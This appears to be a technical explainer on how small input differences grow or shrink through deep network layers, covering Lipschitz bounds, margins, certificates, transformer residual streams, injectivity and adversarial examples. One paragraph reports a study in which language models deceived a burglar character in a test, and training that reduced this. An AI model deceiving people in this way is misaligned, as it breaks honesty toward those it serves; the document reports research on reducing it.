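# How small differences between inputs grow or shrink inside deep networks, and why close hidden representations can still give different outputs

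## Layers, distances and decisions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that inputs such as images or text yield useful outputs. A deep network computes the function in stages, called layers. The first layer turns the input x into a list of numbers h₁, the second turns h₁ into h₂, and so on. In symbols, hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁), where fₖ is the function computed by layer k and h₀ = x. The list hₖ is the input's hidden representation at layer k.

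The last stage produces logits, one score for each possible answer. An image classifier has a logit for every category, and its answer is the category with the highest one. A language model has a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the software running the model then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

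Two slightly different inputs, such as a photograph and a copy with faint noise, or two prompts with one word changed, pass through the same layers. One can measure the distance between their representations at each layer.

### Measuring a difference

The distance between two representations is usually the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. For example, (3, 4) and (3.3, 3.6) differ by (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. This difference is the perturbation, whether someone introduced it on purpose or it separates two natural inputs. Whether 0.5 is large depends on the scale of the numbers, so it often helps to divide by the length of the original representation. Here (3, 4) has length 5, so the relative distance is 0.1.

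Suppose the next layer triples the first number and halves the second. The representations become (9, 2) and (9.9, 1.8), and the perturbation now has length 0.92. The layer has lengthened it by a factor of about 1.84, which is called its gain. The relative distance is still 0.1, because the layer happened to lengthen the representation by the same factor. Differences can therefore grow with depth when measured by one distance but not by the other.

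*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) uses a different measure of distance. Xiang fed language models two different prompts followed by the same continuation and compared the hidden representations along it. Xiang scaled the difference by the spread of representations across different continuations, since a trace of the prompt can be read only if it stands out against the variation that the later text causes.

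A layer's gain depends on the direction of the perturbation. The layer in the example triples a perturbation along the first coordinate and halves one along the second. Every matrix has such a set of perpendicular directions, and its gains along them are called its singular values, here 3 and 0.5. The largest, 3, is the spectral norm. In many dimensions, the spectral norm can be a poor guide to what usually happens. Suppose a matrix acts on 1,000 numbers and has one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.5. It lengthens the worst perturbation tenfold but shrinks a randomly oriented one, on average, to a little under 0.6 of its length. For this reason, *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of language models as dynamical systems, computes both the worst and the average stretching for parts of a transformer.

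Most layers are not plain matrices, and their gain also depends on the starting point. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output responds to very small changes in the input at a given point. For the map from (a, b) to (a², ab), the Jacobian at (2, 1) predicts that adding 0.01 to a will change the output by (0.04, 0.01), and the true change is (0.0401, 0.01). For an increase of 1, the predicted change is (4, 1) and the true change is (5, 1). The Jacobian is exact for infinitesimal differences but can be inaccurate for the difference between two real inputs.

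The Lipschitz constant is the largest gain over all pairs of inputs, so it does not depend on the point. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the exact value as 1/4 in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, correcting a figure of 1 in the earlier literature. The sigmoid reaches that gain only near zero. A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only a neighbourhood, can be much smaller. For sigmoid inputs above 5, it is below 0.007. Some functions have only local constants. For example, squaring a number has a gain of at most 2 between 0 and 1, but no finite limit over all numbers.

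Whether a small change in the logits alters the prediction depends on the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. With logits of 7.2, 6.9 and 1.0, the margin is 0.3. Lowering the first by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 reverses the choice, but the same change would not reverse it if the margin were 5. If the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is known, the margin can be used to calculate a certificate, a distance from the input within which the prediction provably cannot change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with such guarantees, that a certificate guarantees only stability, so a network that is confidently wrong about an input remains wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

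### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and several features of that design directly affect what happens to a perturbation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer as implemented in the Llama family of open models, whose design many later models share. The model first looks up a vector for each token in the text. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions by computing, for each token, a weighted average of values derived from that token and the ones before it. The feed-forward block processes each position separately.

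Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that

h_new = h + F(normalise(h)),

where F is the block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this running vector the name residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the blocks so far, and whatever a block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it. The same holds for differences. If two inputs differ by δ before a block, they differ afterwards by δ plus the difference between the two block outputs. The perturbation passes through the addition at full length, and it shrinks only if the block produces something that points against it.

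Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size before each block. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of entries. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the mean. RMSNorm discards length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) give the same result. Because the model normalises once more before computing the logits, two final representations that point the same way give identical scores even if they are far apart. Relative distance is also a more natural measure here than absolute distance, because a small perturbation of a given length changes a block's input ten times as much when the representation has length 10 as when it has length 100.

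A transformer produces text one token at a time. It computes logits for the next token, and the software uses them to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) describes how, in practice, the software stores the attention block's intermediate results for earlier positions and reuses them. A small difference at one position can therefore affect every later token. If a different token is picked, it also becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

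### Two questions

Whether two inputs that are close at one layer stay close at later layers is a separate question from whether the network gives them the same output. A perturbation can stay tiny all the way to the logits and still change the decision if the top two logits are nearly equal, while another can grow a hundredfold without changing the decision because the gap between the top two logits is large.

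*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) proves that if two texts have identical residual streams at every position in any one layer, the model gives them the same next-token probabilities. Many studies compare representations at only one position, often the last. A match there is not enough, because later attention blocks can bring in differences from other positions. The proof also gives no guarantee for representations that are similar but not identical, even when all positions are compared.

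The first alarming results came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the common expectation that a network which classifies well will tolerate changes too slight for a person to see. Given an image and a wrong label, they used optimisation to look for the smallest change that would make the network choose that label while keeping every pixel in its permitted range. They could not solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so they used an approximate search. It succeeded for every image they tried, on small networks for handwritten digits and on two large image networks of the time. For the large network AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the network labelled the altered pictures as ostriches although they looked unchanged. They named such inputs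 adversarial examples. Brau and colleagues note that Biggio and colleagues had independently found that small, deliberate changes could defeat simpler classifiers.

The digit experiments also compared these perturbations with random noise. One network with two hidden layers made errors on 1.54% of test images. Perturbations with an average size of 0.065 per pixel made it misclassify every image they targeted, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, so the direction of a perturbation mattered far more than its size. The weakness also carried over between separately trained networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data, computed perturbations against the first and enlarged them to size 0.1. The second network misclassified 43% of the perturbed images, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size.

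Small numerical differences can change a model's output even when nobody has searched for them. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of the result, and that order can change with the number of processors or the number of requests the software handles at once. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on the same questions under twelve hardware and batch settings, using greedy decoding, which ought to give identical text. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged at that word. The accuracy of one reasoning model on competition mathematics varied across the settings with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The AI company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism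 in LLM Inference* that users of commercial models have the same problem. This variation also leaves researchers unsure whether a small gain on a benchmark comes from a better method or from different hardware.

The second question also matters to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, because some of their methods assume that a model will treat two inputs alike if it represents them almost alike. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) based a training method on this assumption in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They paired prompts in which the model advises itself with prompts in which it advises a burglar, Bob, and adjusted the weights to bring the two representations closer at one layer. They hoped that a model that represents others as it represents itself would deceive them less. In a test where Bob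 asks which room holds the valuable object, the share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to about 17% for Mistral-7B and from 100% to about 9% for Gemma-2-27B.

Deception fell sharply, but changes in distance only loosely explain why. In Gemma, the average squared difference stayed at 0.527 across the feed-forward layers, though it fell across the attention layers. In Mistral, the feed-forward figure fell from 0.107 to 0.078, yet the model still deceived Bob in 99.7% of cases when the setting changed to a treasure hunt. Both models still correctly identified where Bob believed an object to be when his view differed from theirs, so they still distinguished him from themselves. The training also changed the weights, and therefore how the layers respond to a difference of a given size, so closeness alone may not account for the honest answers.

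Three kinds of evidence bear on the two questions, and they are easy to confuse. Proofs cover the worst case, the most that any permitted perturbation could do. A small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one, as Szegedy and colleagues stress, does not show that any exist. The theory of networks with random weights covers the typical case, whether nearby inputs tend to converge with depth (order) or separate (chaos). Measurements cover particular trained networks on particular inputs, and the results can differ greatly from both the worst case and the typical case. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed Jacobians for every layer of three language models on 1,000 text samples. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective number of directions in which a small early perturbation could still have a noticeable effect at the end of the network was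 about 326 with random initial weights and about 42 after training. Xiang's work also shows a gap between proof and measurement. Xiang's theorem shows that a prompt's direct trace in the hidden representations must eventually fade almost in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. But its constant is so large that it gives no useful bound at the lengths Xiang measured, where the trace in trained models faded more slowly, roughly as t to the power −0.55 to −0.7.

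## Why a small hidden distance does not force the same output

A network can be split at any layer into a first part h and a second part g, so that the logits for an input x are g(h(x)). Because g depends on the input only through h(x), two inputs x and x′ must give the same logits if h(x) and h(x′) are equal, but not necessarily if they are only close.

If two hidden representations are equal, the logits computed from them are also equal, however different the original inputs were, because a function gives the same result when applied to the same value.

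Suppose instead that the two representations lie a distance ε apart, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. By the definition of L,

‖g(h(x)) − g(h(x′))‖ ≤ L·ε,

where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. The logits can differ, but by no more than L·ε.

To get from the logits to the chosen class, one needs the margin m at x. For another class to win, its logit must catch up with the leader's, so the gap between the two must shrink by at least m. The most efficient way to close a gap is to lower one logit and raise the other by equal amounts. A change of length 1 split in this way moves each logit by 0.707 and closes the gap by 1.414, or √2. A change of length L·ε therefore closes it by at most √2·L·ε, and the class cannot change if

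m > √2·L·ε.

Dividing m by √2·L gives the certificate m/(√2·L), measured here in hidden space. The factor √2 applies to Euclidean distance. In Brau and colleagues' general theorem, the factor becomes 2 when we measure a perturbation by its largest entry.

A small ε alone does not guarantee the same output, because L may be large and m small. No fixed threshold can guarantee it either for a classifier that accepts a continuous range of inputs and gives at least two answers. Suppose that representations less than 0.001 apart always received the same class. Any two points in a connected region can be joined by a path of steps shorter than 0.001. Each step would preserve the class, so the two ends would share it, and the classifier would give the same answer everywhere. A classifier with at least two answers must therefore give different classes to some points that are arbitrarily close together.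 For this reason, as Brau and colleagues note, a "Lipschitz classifier" is strictly a classifier whose logits, rather than its decisions, are Lipschitz.

### A two-coordinate example

Suppose the hidden representation has two entries, a and b, and the rest of the network multiplies them by the matrix

W = [[50, −50], [−50, 50]].

The logits are 50(a − b) and −50(a − b), so the first class has the larger logit when a > b, and the second when b > a. W has singular values of 100 along the direction (1, −1) and 0 along (1, 1), so its spectral norm, and hence L, is 100.

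The points (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) are 0.0141 apart, a relative distance of about 2%. Their cosine similarity is 0.9998, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Yet the first point has logits (0.5, −0.5) and the second has (−0.5, 0.5), so they get opposite classes, each with a margin of 1.

The certificate at either point is 1/(√2 × 100), or 0.00707. The decision boundary is the line a = b, which runs halfway between the points and is also 0.00707 from each, so the certificate could not be larger. Brau and colleagues explain that, for this to happen with two classes, the gap between the logits must change at the maximum permitted rate all the way to the boundary.

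The certificate is usually smaller than the true distance to the nearest boundary. Suppose we add a third entry c, equal to 0 at both points, and a third class with the logit 1,000c − 5,000. The third class has the largest logit only when c is at least about 5, so the nearest boundary does not move. But L is now 1,000, and the certificate falls to 0.000707. A perturbation larger than the certificate may therefore leave the predicted class unchanged.

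Hidden representations that are far apart can also give the same output. In the original example, (10.51, 10.50) is 14.1 away from (0.51, 0.50), a thousand times as far as the point with the opposite class. The two points have exactly the same logits because they differ only along (1, 1), where the gain is zero.

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, gives the general rule for small perturbations in a language model. Bell measures the change in the predicted token probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small hidden perturbation δ, it is approximately

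½ δᵀFδ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, gives each direction a weight according to how strongly the predictions depend on it. In the two-coordinate example, the weight is about 3,900 along (1, −1) and zero along (1, 1). For the step from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), the formula predicts a divergence of 0.39, and the true value is 0.46.

Bell also compared the directions that matter for predictions with the directions in which the representations of different prompts differ. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the agreement in five language models ranged from 0.33 to 0.77. So the ordinary distance between two prompts' representations mixes differences that affect the next token with others that hardly affect it.

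The formula is unreliable for large changes. Bell deleted the 128 directions in a middle layer of Mistral-7B to which the model's loss was most sensitive, and the resulting predictions diverged from the originals by only 0.06. Keeping those directions and deleting everything else produced a divergence of at least 5. A direction can evidently have a strong effect per unit of length and still contribute little to the representation as a whole. However, Bell estimated these directions from only 200 samples, and different halves of the data gave different sets.

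### Why the number itself means little

The scale of a hidden layer is partly arbitrary. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so dividing its input by 1,000 divides its output by 1,000. If all the weights and biases that produce a layer are divided by 1,000, and the weights applied to its output are multiplied by 1,000, the network still computes exactly the same function.

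In the example, the two points become (0.00051, 0.00050) and (0.00050, 0.00051), and the entries of W become 50,000 and −50,000. The distance falls from 0.0141 to 0.0000141, but the logits don't change, so the points still get opposite classes. L rises to 100,000, and the certificate shrinks a thousandfold along with the distance, so the points are still twice as far apart as the certificate allows. Whether a hidden distance of 0.00001 is small or large therefore depends on the weights that follow.

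Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, use this symmetry to criticise a different kind of bound, which limits how far the output moves when the weights change. A bound that depends on the scale of the weights can overstate the true change without limit, because rescaling can inflate the bound without changing the function. The same objection applies to distances between representations.

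A similar cancellation occurs at the output. In *LiST*, a method for training robust image classifiers, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) consider dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfident probabilities. This shrinks the margin and L by the same factor, so the certificate stays the same. A large margin by itself is therefore no more informative than a small distance. Both kinds of rescaling leave L·ε/m unchanged, and the guarantee requires this ratio to be below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

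Relative distance partly solves this problem because it doesn't change when a whole layer is rescaled. Dividing the layer by 1,000 shortens the perturbation and the representation equally, so the two points remain 2% apart. This correction matters because transformer representations tend to lengthen with depth. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) measured the distances between the most similar prompts in Llama and Qwen models. The raw distances grew from layer to layer, but they stayed roughly constant when divided by the average length of the representations. RMSNorm makes the same correction inside the network by discarding length.

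But we can also rescale each neuron separately. Suppose the example has a third hidden entry that equals 1 for both inputs, which makes the relative distance about 1.2%. If we multiply that entry by 1,000 and divide the weights applied to it by 1,000, the function stays the same, but the relative distance becomes about 800 times smaller because the large shared entry dominates the length of both vectors. Two representations can therefore look almost identical by relative distance or cosine similarity merely because they share a large entry.

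Normalisation does not remove the sensitivity of the later weights either. If RMSNorm comes before W, the two points become (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01), which are still close together and still have opposite classes. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which is 0.505 for both points, leaving (0.005, −0.005) and (−0.005, 0.005). It then scales these up to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), ignoring the small constant that software adds to avoid division by zero. The distance grows from 0.0141 to 2.83, a gain of 200, and the two vectors end up pointing in opposite directions.

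### How much gain a disagreement requires

The inequality also works in reverse. Suppose two representations a distance r apart get different classes, each with a margin of at least m. Between them, the gap between the two winning logits must go from m or more in favour of one class to m or more in favour of the other, a total change of at least 2m. The gap can change by at most √2·L·r, so

L ≥ √2·m/r.

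For the two points in the example, this gives √2 × 1/0.0141 = 100, which is the spectral norm of W. No function with a smaller Lipschitz constant could separate the two points with those margins.

Computing L exactly for a deep network is hard, but this lower bound requires only a single pair of inputs with different answers. If two representations 0.001 apart lead to different tokens, each with a margin of 1, the remaining layers must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1,414. Such a large value need not indicate a fault, because a network that has to distinguish "the bank approved the loan" from "the bank approved the loans" may represent the two sentences almost identically at an early layer and need a large gain later to treat them differently.

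### Contraction is not erasure

In exact arithmetic, later layers can amplify a difference between two inputs even after earlier layers have made it very small. Twenty layers that each halve a perturbation reduce it to about a millionth of its length, and later layers with a combined gain of a million restore that length. Only a layer that maps two different vectors to the same vector permanently removes the difference. A function that never does this is called injective.

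*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts have different hidden representations at the last token after a transformer's last layer. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, random initial weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps of moderate size. It holds even though many steps inside a transformer are not injective. For example, RMSNorm merges vectors that differ only in length, and averaging in the attention block can merge different sets of vectors.

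The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their representations as a function of the network's weights. If every component of the network is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, then this distance is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights at which the distance is not zero, so it cannot be zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same representation. A gradient-descent step can stretch and bend the space of weights but, outside a set that itself has no volume, it cannot flatten a region with volume into one without, so the probability is still zero after training.

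The theorem has exceptions. Two tokens with the same initial vector are indistinguishable. Von Strauss, who extended the result to intermediate layers, notes that ReLU networks fall just outside its formal scope, because ReLU has a corner at zero, and that the argument does not cover clipped updates or training with low-precision numbers. The theorem therefore describes an idealised model with real-valued weights.

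Tests on actual models agree with this. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token representations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any pair was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. The pair that was closest after the first layer therefore ended at least 0.620 apart, so its distance grew at least several hundredfold. Some of that growth comes from the vectors getting longer, if the pattern that von Strauss found holds here, and attention may have brought in differences from earlier positions, so the figure does not measure only how much the layers amplify a difference at the last position.

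The same group also showed that these differences can be used to recover the input. Their algorithm, SipIt, starts from the hidden states at all positions of one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the stored state, then repeats this for each later position. It recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a slower method on GPT-2 that searches among continuous vectors and chooses tokens only at the end. It recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Most failures involved common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbors. Equal states were still easy to tell from merely close ones. When the text was right, the recomputed states matched the stored ones almost to the last digit, and after a wrong token the accumulated error was about ten orders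 of magnitude larger.

Injectivity guarantees that a difference survives, but the difference can be very small. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had already proved that the final representations of some pairs of prompts come arbitrarily close. If two sequences are identical except that one repeats the last token once more, their final representations converge as the sequences grow, provided that the influence of a token's position fades with distance. In the language model Gemma 7B, strings of about 50 repeated digits brought the difference close to the smallest that the number format could represent. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations apart. Gemini 1.5, when asked for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains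 this error, though they did not measure Gemini's internal states.

The two theorems are compatible because the distance can have no useful minimum and still never be exactly zero. The five billion pairs came from ordinary text and code, where long runs of a repeated digit are rare, so the minimum distances in that sample do not bound those for other prompts. Von Strauss also measures how fragile the distinctions are. If noise moves every representation by less than half the smallest distance between any two, all of them stay distinct. Larger shifts may merge some of them, as happened to 1,713 pairs when von Strauss rounded the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to four bits.

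In the split network, injectivity means that g always has enough information to give two different prompts different outputs. Whether those outputs differ noticeably depends on g's gain in the direction in which the prompts' hidden states differ. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to next-token probabilities, so two different prompts almost surely produce at least slightly different probabilities, though they can still share the same most probable token.

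### Conditions that secure equal outputs

Any one of three conditions guarantees the same answer. The first is that everything the later layers receive is exactly equal. The second is that both representations lie in a region where g is constant. For example, if every neuron in the next ReLU layer receives a negative input from both representations, the layer outputs only zeros and the difference disappears, unless a residual connection carries it past the layer. The third condition is weaker and requires only that both representations lie in a region where the chosen class is constant. A small distance between two points does not show that they lie on the same side of a class boundary.

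The third condition is a margin larger than √2·L·ε. The constant L need not hold across the whole hidden space, only along the entire straight line between the two representations. The margin condition is useful because it also covers inputs that nobody has tried, whereas anyone who has both inputs can run the network on them and compare the answers.

In a transformer, ε must account for every token position that the later layers read. The input to g is a table with one vector per position, and the distance between two such tables is the square root of the sum of the squared distances across positions. If 10,000 positions each differ by 0.001, the total distance is 0.1, a hundred times the distance at any single position. A bound on the last position alone is enough only after the final attention block, where the remaining steps treat each position separately. Even then, the bound covers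 only the next token, because differences at earlier positions can still change the tokens after it.

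## Worst-case bounds and how they multiply with depth

To compute a certificate, one needs a value of L that provably covers every pair of inputs. The oldest method bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results. Suppose one layer has Lipschitz constant A and the next has B. Two inputs a distance r apart leave the first layer at most A·r apart, and they leave the second at most B·A·r apart. Together, the two layers therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at most A·B. Repeating the argument for K layers gives

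L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

A fully connected or convolutional layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a bias. The bias cancels out of the difference between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the matrix. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound for a plain ReLU network is therefore the product of its matrices' spectral norms.

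Szegedy and colleagues computed these norms for AlexNet and found values between 2.75 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and between 3.12 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. These are modest gains, but their product is about 793,000, even without the normalisation layers. With that value for L, a margin of 10 certifies a distance of only 0.000009.

### Residual blocks

Transformer blocks, like the residual blocks of many image networks, compute x + F(x). Let the added branch F have Lipschitz constant c, so that a perturbation δ changes the branch's output by some vector e of length at most c‖δ‖. The perturbation after the block, δ + e, is longest when e points along δ and shortest when e points the opposite way, so

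(1 − c)‖δ‖ ≤ ‖δ + e‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖δ‖.

If c is below 1, the block's gain for any perturbation lies between 1 − c and 1 + c. For c = 0.1, the range is 0.9 to 1.1. Over 100 such blocks, the range widens to 0.9¹⁰⁰ to 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027 to 13,800.

The true gain can lie anywhere in this range. If every branch computes 0.1x, the perturbation grows 13,800-fold, and if every branch computes −0.1x, it shrinks to 0.000027 of its original length. If the two kinds alternate, the total gain is about 0.6. If each branch adds a difference of the maximum permitted length at right angles to the existing one, each block has a gain of √1.01, and the total gain is about 1.64. All four networks have the same c and the same depth. Their gains differ because they also depend on the direction of each block's change relative to the perturbation that reaches it, which c does not measure.

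The range narrows quickly as c decreases. With c = 0.01, 100 blocks have a total gain between 0.37 and 2.7. With c = 1, the upper limit is about 10³⁰, and the lower limit is zero because a branch that computes −x cancels its input.

If c is below 1, a block cannot map two different inputs to the same output. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) uses a result of Behrmann and colleagues that shows how to recover the input x from the output y. The method starts with a guess for x and repeatedly replaces it with y − F(x). Each step multiplies the error by at most c, so with c = 0.1 each step reduces the error at least tenfold.

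Luo and colleagues extend the upper bound to any network whose branches split and rejoin. Their bound is the product of the Lipschitz constants along each path from input to output, summed over all paths. A stack of 100 residual blocks has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, since each path takes either the branch or the direct connection at every block, and the sum is again (1 + c)¹⁰⁰.

### Why the product overshoots

Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Their matrices, diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2), each have a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. But the second layer undoes the first, so the true gain is 1 in every direction. For 50 such pairs in a row, the bound is about 10³⁰ and the true gain is 1.

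The bound is reached only if the perturbation leaves each layer along the direction that the next layer stretches most. A single perturbation can rarely do this at every layer. How closely the layers of trained language models line up in this way has to be measured, because it cannot be determined from their separate spectral norms.

Activation functions cause a second kind of overshoot. A network with two hidden neurons can compute

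ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|,

which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The two weight matrices each have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. To reach a gain of 2, both neurons would have to respond fully and push the output the same way. Here only one of them is active at a time.

Biases also affect the gain, although the product ignores them. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x and has a gain of 1. If we add a bias of 10 inside each ReLU, both neurons are active when x is near zero, so the network computes 2x there and has a gain of 2. Both networks have the same weight matrices, so a bound that uses only those matrices cannot be below 2 for either.

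### Exact computation is hard

For a given input, each ReLU neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. A network with one hidden layer multiplies a small change in that input by M₂DM₁, where M₁ and M₂ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of M₂DM₁ over all the on/off patterns that some input can produce. With n hidden neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

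In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) prove that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks. They show that a fast method for doing so would also solve a known NP-hard problem, maximising a certain kind of quadratic function over a high-dimensional cube. No algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Luo and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Jordan and Dimakis that even approximating the constant is intractable under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These results concern the hardest networks, so they do not rule out good bounds for a particular network.

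Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, reduces the overshoot by examining neighbouring layers together. It splits each weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. It then assigns the square root of the stretch to each of the activation layers before and after the matrix. For each activation layer, it searches for the on-off pattern of neurons that gives the largest gain, then multiplies these gains to get the bound. If a layer's most-stretched output direction differs from the direction the next layer stretches most, the neurons between them can only partly correct the mismatch, and the bound falls.

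In an ideal case, the saving is a factor of π for each activation layer. Let u be the direction in which one layer sends its most-stretched perturbation, and let v be the direction that the next layer stretches most. The activation layer can switch neurons off, and the sum of the terms uᵢvᵢ is largest in absolute value when it keeps only the positive terms or only the negative ones. When u = v, this sum is 1. For independent random directions in many dimensions, it approaches 1/π, because the average of |UV| for two independent standard normal variables is 2/π and half of the terms are positive. If each matrix also has one singular value far above the rest, the saving for a network with five weight matrices and four activation layers is a factor of π⁴, or about 97.

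The reduction was much smaller for trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained small ReLU networks, with 20 neurons per layer, on a function of two variables. With only two inputs, they could also search a fine grid for the largest gain, which gives a good estimate of the true Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest gain on the grid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
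| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The measured gain rose less than threefold from four layers to ten, while the product bound rose almost 600-fold. SeqLip lowered the ten-layer bound by a factor of about 8, against an ideal reduction of π⁹, or about 30,000, and the result was still 144 times the largest gain on the grid. For a ten-layer handwritten-digit classifier, SeqLip lowered the bound from 4.5 million to 820,000. For AlexNet, with different weights from those Szegedy and colleagues used, it lowered the bound from 36.2 million to about 5.45 million. The 5.45 million figure is an approximation, not a guaranteed bound, because it uses only the 200 largest singular values of each layer.

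Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call the plain product the "worst bound" and compare several alternatives. One, by Combettes and Pesquet, averages many products of norms. Most of these products combine some neighbouring matrices before taking norms, which accounts for cancellations between them. For diag(2, ½), a ReLU layer and diag(½, 2), the bound is 2.5, the average of 1 (the norm of the combined matrix) and 4 (the product of the separate norms). The number of products to average doubles with every activation layer. One of Pintore and Després's own bounds replaces every weight with its absolute value, multiplies the matrices and takes the norm of the result. It measures perturbations by the largest or the sum of their entries' absolute values instead of by Euclidean length, and for this example it gives exactly 1. However, it does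 not account for cancellations between positive and negative weights, so it still gives 2 for the network that computes |x|.

### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduces LipSDP, a method that avoids the search over on-off patterns. LipSDP uses only the fact that the slope of ReLU, like that of many other activation functions, lies between 0 and 1.

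Take two inputs that differ by δ. Hidden neuron i receives a change vᵢ and passes on a change wᵢ. Because of the limit on the slope, wᵢ never has the opposite sign to vᵢ and is never larger in size, so wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) cannot be negative. LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ such that

‖output change‖² − ρ‖δ‖² + 2 Σ λᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ 0

for every δ and every w. Since the sum over neurons cannot be negative, the first two terms together cannot be positive. The output change is therefore at most √ρ times as long as δ, so √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

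The network that computes |x| is small enough to solve by hand. Its two neurons receive the changes δ and −δ, and the output changes by w₁ + w₂. With both multipliers set to 1, the left side simplifies to

(1 − ρ)δ² − (w₁ − w₂ − δ)²,

which is never positive if ρ = 1. LipSDP thus proves the exact constant, 1, where the product bound gives 2.

For larger networks, a computer finds ρ and the multipliers by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation in which the solver can reach the global optimum. The most accurate practical version, LipSDP-Neuron, uses one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer, which is faster but looser, uses one per layer. Increasing the size of a single hidden layer from 500 to 3,000 neurons raised LipSDP-Neuron's running time from about 5 seconds to over 12 minutes, roughly a 140-fold increase. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network with 500 hidden layers and 50,000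 neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by dividing it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, which brings back the overshoot at every join.

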